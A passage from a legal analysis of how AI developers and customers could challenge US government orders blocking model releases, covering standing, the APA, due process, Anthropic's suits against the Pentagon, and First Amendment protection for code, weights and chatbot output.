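A plaintiff needs standing, which means the order injured it and a ruling in its favour would help remedy that injury. A developer that cannot release its own model will almost always have standing, but customers may find it harder to establish. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers using Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), so the order covered them directly. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

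A customer with only American staff would have had to trace its injury to the Commerce Department, even though Anthropic made the decision to cut everyone off. Courts accept an indirect injury of this kind if the third party's reaction was predictable, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The remedy is a bigger problem because, under *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction should normally go no further than the plaintiff needs. A judge could have allowed Anthropic to serve Legion's Canadian developers, but Anthropic might not have switched a model back on for one customer.

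The agency's action must usually be final as well. The June letter to Anthropic probably was, because it took effect at once and threatened penalties. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to undo building work on land it considered a protected wetland. The agency argued that they could not sue until it took them to court. Meanwhile, their potential fines grew by up to $75,000 a day. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they could sue right away. By contrast, the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 had no legal effect, so the company had no final action to challenge.

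Companies usually sue agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a judge set aside an action that exceeds the agency's powers, lacks adequate reasons or breaks procedural rules. However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts most Commerce actions taken under it from the APA, including the APA's rules on court review. A developer that received another letter like the one Anthropic received could still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had acted ultra vires, meaning entirely outside its powers. An ultra vires claim is much harder to prove than an ordinary legal error.

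In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged Commerce's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. It argued that the export statute did not allow restrictions for human-rights reasons. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused a preliminary injunction. It held that the company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its power and violated a clear prohibition in the statute. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims, known as ultra vires claims, to a "Hail Mary pass".

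| Government action | Can the developer get ordinary review? | What else could it argue? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request, as with GPT-5.6 | No, because nothing binds it | That officials coerced it unconstitutionally |
| Export-control letter, as with Fable 5 | No, because the export statute excludes the APA | Constitutional and ultra vires claims |
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not until there is a final order | Constitutional claims |
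| Final order under the FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Constitutional claims |

### Did the agency have the power?

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law as they had for forty years. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, as Mark and Scher explain. The June order would be weak on consistency, because Commerce had advised companies three times that remote use of software is not an export.

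Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds more evidence against Commerce in the department's own rules. In 2016 Commerce wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing. The essay answers that access to a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible, since sharing object code does not count as one just because reconstruction is possible. A judge might distinguish the two cases if Commerce showed that distillation had become cheap and easy.

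A developer would have a good chance of winning this argument on an ordinary reading of the export rules. But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA, which does not apply here. A developer bringing an ultra vires claim would have to persuade the judge that Commerce's reading was plainly wrong, which may not be possible in a new dispute about the meaning of "release".

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the EPA from making power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to an AI approval regime, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and they conclude that no existing agency has the power to create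 such a regime. Commerce could argue that an order against two models is much narrower. But the reasoning behind the order would also let Commerce shut foreigners out of any American hosted model, which is a power over the whole industry.

A developer could also cite the Supreme Court's ruling on President Trump's emergency tariffs against any official who claims that a few general words in a statute authorise a licensing regime for AI. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets the President "regulate" imports, but the majority did not read that word as a power to tax them.

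The ruling would help a company less than it may seem. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. In addition, the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, whereas the purpose of export law is to restrict exports.

A new statute would remove most of these objections. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, so a developer could dispute only the limits of that power. A judge would decide independently what "present or impending" means, but would defer much more to the Secretary on whether the risk from Model X is closer to 2 percent or 0.1 percent, because that is a question of fact and prediction.

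The statute could still expose the rules to legal challenge if it made officials write them too quickly. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the department 180 days to make rules on safety frameworks and evaluators' licences, and requires it to take public comments first. Mark and Scher describe a normal schedule of up to 90 days for White House review of the proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for comments, and up to 90 days for a second review. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting. If the department skipped steps to meet the deadline, a developer could challenge the rules and perhaps the licence of the evaluator who reported its model.

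Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from both White House review and public comment. This would save time and give companies fewer grounds to sue. But the department would lose a chance to hear from outside experts if one of its tests doesn't work.

### Did the agency reason adequately?

The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency's decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In that case, the Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts without considering whether to require airbags alone.

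In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Court let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing power plants, that permanently buried waste would not leak.

The Secretary could therefore choose the evaluator's estimate for Model X over the developer's, as long as he explained why. His order would be open to challenge if he ignored the developer's reply, or if he blocked Model X but left an equally capable rival on sale without giving a reason. Anthropic's tests in June, which showed other models reproducing the Fable 5 exploit, could have supported a challenge on the second ground if the APA had applied.

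### Anthropic's two suits against the Pentagon

In 2026, judges reached opposite conclusions about how far to defer to the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with the company.

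The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in the D.C. Circuit and sued over the other designation in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. They had relied on a claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models, but backed away from that claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black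 box" model, which left only their claim that they couldn't trust the company.

Lin compared that claim with what officials had done. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the Pentagon. After the designation, his department kept negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here". Lin found the designation arbitrary and contrary to the procurement statute, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Anthropic lost a separate ultra vires claim (that the government had acted beyond its legal authority). The government had already appealed her preliminary injunction of 26 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

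The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology and had not exceeded any limit on his authority. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

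The two courts applied different statutes, but they also seem to disagree about what makes a company risky. Lin thought it important that Claude was no more dangerous than its competitors. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier could be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so if unpredictability were enough to justify blocking a release, an official could block any of them.

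The D.C. Circuit's decision matters more for future blocks, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would send cases to the federal district court in Washington, which must follow that decision. But the case was about what the Pentagon buys and which suppliers its contractors can use, and Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public. A court may defer less to an official who stops a company from selling a model at all.

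Lin's ruling is also a limited precedent because officials had said openly that they were angry with Anthropic, and their own conduct contradicted their security claims. An order would be much harder to overturn if the official had a serious evaluator's report on Model X and wrote down his reasons before acting.

### Was the procedure fair?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property from a person or company without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man whose disability benefits had stopped argued that he was entitled to a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors: his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government.

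Mark and Scher call due-process concerns about approval regimes "negligible" in their summary, but write in their detailed analysis that approval regulation "may implicate" procedural due process. The main risk arises when the government revokes a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia wanted to suspend an uninsured driver's licence after a child on a bicycle hit his car, and would not hear evidence that the accident wasn't his fault. The Supreme Court held that, before suspending the licence, the state had to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility that he was liable. An AI developer might also deserve a hearing before losing its licence.

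A developer applying for its first licence has a weaker claim. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), an applicant needs a legitimate entitlement to a benefit, not just a hope of getting it. Mark and Scher advise Congress to say exactly when an entitlement begins and to make licences expire, so that no developer holds one indefinitely. A developer whose model passes the agency's tests has a much better claim if the law says the agency "shall" approve any model that passes than if it says the agency "may" do so.

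That analysis concerns licensing. A developer under an emergency order is probably in a stronger position than a first-time license applicant, because the developer could legally release its model until the order arrived.

In a real emergency, courts allow the government to act before a hearing. Mark and Scher cite a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food first and hear the owner later. They expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous model if the government has evidence of an impending emergency. Judge Lin found no such urgency in the Pentagon case. The department dated its formal determination 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in a brief that it did not receive the document until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

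A developer could also argue that the government violated due process by withholding the unclassified evidence behind an order. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it did not bar a due-process claim, and that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. This rule would have helped Anthropic in June, when by its own account officials gave it only verbal evidence, though it would not have entitled the company to see classified material.

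Two other constitutional claims are less promising. A developer could argue that officials had no rational basis for treating it differently from its rivals. Mark and Scher think this is very unlikely to succeed, but advise regulators to record their reasons for treating developers differently. The government might also owe compensation for blocking a model in which a company had invested heavily, they note, but paying it would not lift the block.

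### Getting a stay while the case runs

The test for a stay, which pauses an order while a court reviews it, comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case. The court weighs much the same factors as for a preliminary injunction, starting with whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win. When the government is the opponent, harm to the government and the public interest largely merge into one factor.

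Lost money usually does not count as irreparable harm. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that financial loss alone qualifies only if it threatens the existence of the business, though losses the company can never recover can sometimes help its case. This standard may explain why Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A small company that depends on one model might be able to prove harm that severe. The largest developers could hardly say that one delayed release would destroy them, so they would have to argue that they could never win back lost customers and their lead over competitors.

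A court may refuse to suspend an order even if the company shows it would suffer irreparable harm. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while it considered the company's case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during an active conflict, and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

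The government could make the same comparison against Model X's developer, citing possible deaths instead of military needs. The developer could answer that a stay would not force the government to use or buy anything. If the developer planned to publish the weights, though, a judge would have good reason to refuse a stay.

| Case | Filed | Ruling on temporary relief | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
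| Anthropic, California | 9 March | Granted on 26 March, after 17 days | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August, after 171 days |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 9 March | Refused on 8 April, after 30 days | Judgment for the government on 25 September, after 200 days |
| Legion, Washington | 23 June | None | Commerce lifted the controls after 7 days, and Legion dropped the case |

These cases moved quickly for federal court, and the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite Anthropic's. If the developer of Model X sued on day 17 and waited as long as Anthropic did for a ruling on temporary relief, it would get one between day 34 and day 47, after the planned release. A final judgment 171 days after filing would come on day 188. The suit's value to the company may therefore depend on the decision on a stay.

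Delay also encourages developers to negotiate. Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days, about as long as the California court took to grant Anthropic temporary relief in March. Anthropic did not join Legion's suit, and told reporters it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". A developer that expects to need officials' cooperation for its next release has a reason not to sue them over this one, although Anthropic was already suing the same administration over the Pentagon's actions.

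Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The law firm, which represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge answered that question.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off its No Fly List and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce likewise reserved the right to "reevaluate" its decision on Anthropic's models.

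### Would the FRONTIER Act's bar on early review survive?

The FRONTIER Act would make a developer wait up to 45 days for a final order before it could bring an ordinary challenge. Congress can generally require this kind of delay. In *Thunder Basin v. Reich* (1994), a coal company wanted to sue before the mine regulator had penalised it, but the Supreme Court made it go through the mine-safety review commission first. Model X's developer would probably have to wait for the final order before claiming in court that the Secretary had misread the statute or ignored evidence.

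The bill's exception for constitutional claims makes the delay easier to defend. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned an employee whom the Central Intelligence Agency dismissed after he said he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not bring an ordinary APA claim, but let his constitutional claims go ahead because Congress had not clearly barred them. That precedent would give a court reason to read the bill's exception broadly enough to cover a claim that a particular order had violated the developer's rights.

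A developer could then argue on day 17 that the wait denied it due process. It would probably lose if the Secretary kept to the bill's timetable. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank's president after a grand jury indicted him. The law allowed up to 90 days from his request for a hearing to a decision. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension had an independent basis. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would get a decision from the department within 30 days of asking for a hearing, and a licensed evaluator's report could serve much the same purpose as the indictment.

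The developer's claim would be stronger if the Secretary acted without such a report, as the bill allows, or missed the deadline. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because he could have served the whole suspension before the state decided whether he deserved it.

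The bar on early review would be most vulnerable if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. Courts presume that Congress wants some review of agency action, but in that case a developer with no constitutional claim would get none. A judge might therefore agree to hear an ultra vires claim. But the order would already have expired, so a win could protect only the developer's later releases.

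## Is releasing a model protected speech?

A developer could claim, on the day an order blocking a model's release arrives, that the order violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". The FRONTIER Act would postpone most other challenges, but not this one. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software as such is speech, or whether an AI model's answers are, so both sides would have to argue from cases about newspapers, encryption programs and film censors.

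### Four things a block can restrict

A block might stop a developer from publishing source code, delivering a model's outputs, selling access to the model, or publishing its weights.

Source code has the strongest claim to protection. People write it for other people to read as well as for computers to run, and two federal appeals courts have held that it is speech. But a developer can publish its training code without releasing the model, so an order blocking the release would not normally affect the code.

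Model outputs have the next strongest claim to protection, because most of them are words and the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on this right to receive information and also argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails.

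Charging for access to a model doesn't weaken the free-speech claim, just as charging for books doesn't weaken a bookshop's. An order that cuts off a hosted model also cuts off all its harmless answers. However, access can include letting the model run programs or log in to other computers, and those actions don't become speech just because a user asked for them in words.

Weights have the weakest claim to protection as speech, because nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. An essay in Lawfare counters that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". A developer might have a stronger argument by comparing weights to ink. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner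 of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, though neither is speech. The government would answer that the tax singled out the press, while a law on dangerous models does not.

### Orders that stop speech in advance

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts are more suspicious of these orders than of punishment afterwards, because the public never hears the speech and the judge has to guess what harm it would have done.

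In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government obtained a temporary order stopping the series, but fifteen days later the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers often treat his words as the test for blocking publication. Justice Byron White stressed that Congress had not authorised such injunctions. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both address White's objection, but Model X would not meet Stewart's test on either estimate of its danger.

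In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction that stopped a Wisconsin magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources, but the Atomic Energy Act covers weapon design information even if a private citizen works it out, and lets the government seek an injunction. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's rights for a time, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

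That September, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, and his ruling does not bind other judges.

Warren's reasoning would help the government block Model X because he gave great weight to the size of the possible disaster. But the way the case ended would help the developer, which could argue that a rival will soon release a similar model anyway. That argument is weaker for frontier models than it was for the bomb article, because a rival developer needs a very large data centre, while the second researcher needed only a library and time. A block might therefore stay effective for months.

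### Code that people read and computers run

In the 1990s American export law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit struck down the licensing rules for such code because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and didn't provide for judicial review. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never finished because the government loosened the rules first. Developers can cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning but not as binding law.

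In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor in Ohio wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The federal appeals court for that region held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York held that a computer program was speech but still upheld an injunction against posting it. The program, DeCSS, unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted it. A programmer could learn something by reading DeCSS, but anyone could also use it to copy a film without understanding the code. The injunction was aimed at the copying, and the court accepted some loss of speech as a side effect.

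Courts reasoned similarly in other cases that Mark and Scher cite, allowing the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software and upholding restrictions on computer files for making guns. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms but not weights, which they compare to object code. The court in *Corley* accepted that even object code can be speech, which weakens their argument a little.

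These cases would help the government most against a model that attacks computers by itself, because its commands can break into a network without anyone reading them. Model X is much more like a book, because its danger comes from a person reading its answers and learning from them.

### What courts have said about chatbot output

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his death. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and that she was "not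 prepared to hold" that they are.

Conway left open whether language models are speech, although Courthouse News reported that she had ruled they are not. She limited her statement to "this stage" of the case, according to an Associated Press report carried by MTSU, a Tennessee university with a First Amendment website. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. FIRE, a free-speech group that opposed the ruling, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

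No later decision appears to have settled the question. On 13 April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked until 6 May, after his ex-girlfriend alleged that he had used it to harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI argued that cutting off a user by court order raises a First Amendment problem. The judge apparently did not address this argument, according to *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech* in The Gold Report, a newsletter that relied on other people's accounts of the hearing. The order was temporary and applied to one user's account, so it is weak support for blocking a model for everyone.

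In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting social-media feeds that recommend posts to children. He compared the feeds to a mirror of each user's interests and did not treat them as the companies' own speech, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. A chatbot's answers also depend on what the user asks, but its developer trains the model to favor some answers and refuse to give others. The developer therefore has a better claim to speech protection than a company whose feed only reflects a user's clicks.

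More rulings should come soon. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes one in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. OpenAI's defense relies partly on the First Amendment. Developers often cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the readers could not sue the publisher for selling a defective one. The court also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

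The best argument for protecting outputs is that officials could otherwise control what hundreds of millions of people read. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes the example of a law requiring chatbots to recognise only two genders. If outputs had no protection, a user could not challenge such a law as censorship. This argument does not depend on chatbots having rights.

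The best argument against treating a model's answers as protected speech is that they may not express anyone's views. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT might call Paul the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. The essay acknowledges that some laws regulating AI outputs could be unconstitutional. A court could accept both arguments by striking down the gender law but allowing an order against a model that helps people build weapons. But officials can cite safety to punish a company whose views they dislike, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

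### How closely would a court examine an order against Model X?

If a court decides a release is not speech, the government needs only a rational reason to block it. If it is speech, the level of scrutiny depends on whether the order targets its content. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise in a park, gets intermediate scrutiny, while a content-based rule gets strict scrutiny, which the government usually fails to satisfy. An order that forbids publication in advance may also have to pass the Pentagon Papers test.

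| How the court sees the block | What the government must show | Model X as a hosted service | Model X as open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a restriction on speech | A rational reason | Upheld | Upheld |
| Content-neutral (intermediate scrutiny) | An important interest, without restricting much more speech than necessary | Probably upheld if the order is limited | Probably upheld |
| Content-based (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it | Struck down if a better filter would be enough | Could go either way |
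| Like stopping a newspaper | Near-certain, immediate and irreparable damage | Struck down | Probably struck down |

The developer would argue for strict scrutiny, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would support that argument. An American group wanted to teach two organisations on the government's terrorist list how to resolve disputes peacefully, but a federal law banned giving them training or expert advice. The Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny because the law restricted the group's speech based on what it said, such as whether it taught a specific skill. Similarly, the evaluator's complaint is that Model X teaches people something.

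The government won *Holder*, however. The Court deferred to officials' view that even peaceful training could help terrorists, and did not require proof that the training would lead to any particular attack. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would support restricting open weights that could help build biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because the law in *Holder* applied only to people who knowingly helped a listed terrorist group, while Model X's developer would be offering the model to the public.

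Under strict scrutiny, the outcome could depend heavily on how the model is released. If the developer hosts Model X, it can add filters, check customers' identities and watch for misuse. A judge could strike down a total ban because these measures would restrict less speech, unless the evaluator had shown that they don't work. The developer loses all of these controls once the weights are public. The government could therefore argue that only a ban on publishing the weights would work, and that the developer could still reach its audience through a hosted service. The government's case would be weaker if it didn't also restrict an equally capable open-weight rival.

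The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok sale-or-ban law in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). It assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found the law content-neutral because the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, regardless of what videos appeared on the app. The Court also accepted the government's prediction that China might misuse the data, without proof that it had already done so.

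A lawyer for the Commerce Department could cite *TikTok* to argue that the government does not have to wait for an attack before acting. But the Court said its ruling was narrow, and it was reviewing a decision by Congress about a company under a foreign rival's influence. A judge might defer less to one official's order against an American developer. Intermediate scrutiny would also apply only if the judge accepted that the order was not about what Model X says.

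The government might also argue that instructions for a crime have no protection. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Model X's developer, by contrast, trained it to refuse requests for criminal instructions.

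### Safeguards for licensing speech

Until the 1960s, several states made cinemas get a censor's approval before showing a film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it to Maryland's board. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set three conditions for this kind of licensing:

- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
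- The court must decide promptly.
- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

*United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) concerned obscene pictures that customs officers had seized at an airport. The Supreme Court read the law as giving the government 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to decide it.

| Design | Time before a court must be involved | Who must go to court and prove the case | Would it meet *Freedman*? |
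|---|---|---|---|
| Court injunction, as in Anthropic's draft | None, since a judge decides first | The government | Yes, if the court rules quickly |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Up to 45 days, and then only if the developer sues | The developer | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No limit unless the company sues | The company | No |
| Full pre-approval | No limit unless the developer sues after a refusal | The developer | No |

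The June export-control order would also fail. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called it a prior restraint or licensing system that left the public uninformed about the threat.

Congress could fix section 8 by requiring the Secretary to sue within about two weeks of a provisional order and prove his case. Pre-approval would be harder to fix, because if the agency had to either approve a model or persuade a judge to stop it, the developer could release Model X whenever the evidence was inconclusive. The law would then work much like an injunction law with a waiting period. Mark and Scher expect approval regimes to survive a First Amendment challenge. But they describe these regimes as requiring companies to demonstrate safety, and also list putting the burden of proof on the government among the safeguards such a regime would need.

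The government would therefore try to show that *Freedman* does not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city can require permits for large events in its parks without *Freedman*'s procedures, because the permits do not depend on what anyone plans to say. Officials still need clear standards, and applicants need effective court review. A licence might qualify as content-neutral if it depended on whether a model can break into a computer, but probably not if it depended on which questions the model answers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, even though it's unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because Congress can't know how a court would classify the law.

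### Making developers publish safety information

A disclosure law makes developers say things they might prefer not to, though it does not stop anyone from speaking. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can fairly easily require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising, and they are stricter when a law requires a company to give an opinion.

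Two rulings against California in 2024 worry supporters of AI disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that the state probably could not make social-media companies report whether and how they define categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court reached the same conclusion about making companies assess how their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though they would have given these assessments only to the state.

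A developer could make a similar argument against a duty to assess catastrophic risk. The government would reply that a test result, such as the number of times a jailbreak worked, is a fact. The evaluator's 2 percent estimate is much closer to a controversial opinion, and Model X's developer could object to publishing that estimate as its own. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because the evaluator would write the report, so the developer would not have to endorse it.

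If a court struck down these rules, officials would have less evidence to justify blocking a model's release. The original FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adding similar rules, and it does not say whether that bar would end if the federal rules were struck down, so the country could be left with neither federal nor state rules.

### Pressure without an order

Officials can violate the First Amendment without issuing an order if they threaten a company to make it punish or suppress someone else's speech. They may still criticise speech and try to persuade companies. In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, including the National Rifle Association. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the association's First Amendment claim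 go forward. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts look at the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company saw a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 falls somewhere between persuasion and coercion. The Commerce Department had power over the company and had used it against Anthropic two weeks earlier. But officials only made a request, and OpenAI described the talks as collaborative. Officials had been blunter with Anthropic before June. According to Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis was unclear. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression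 at risk.

A claim under *Vullo* also requires showing that officials meant to punish or suppress speech. The government would say its concern was what GPT-5.6 could do to computer networks, not any view the model might express. A customer who lost access would also have trouble establishing a right to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, partly because the platforms had often acted on their own judgement. OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with GPT-5.6, so a customer would have to show that the company would have released the model more widely if officials had not intervened.

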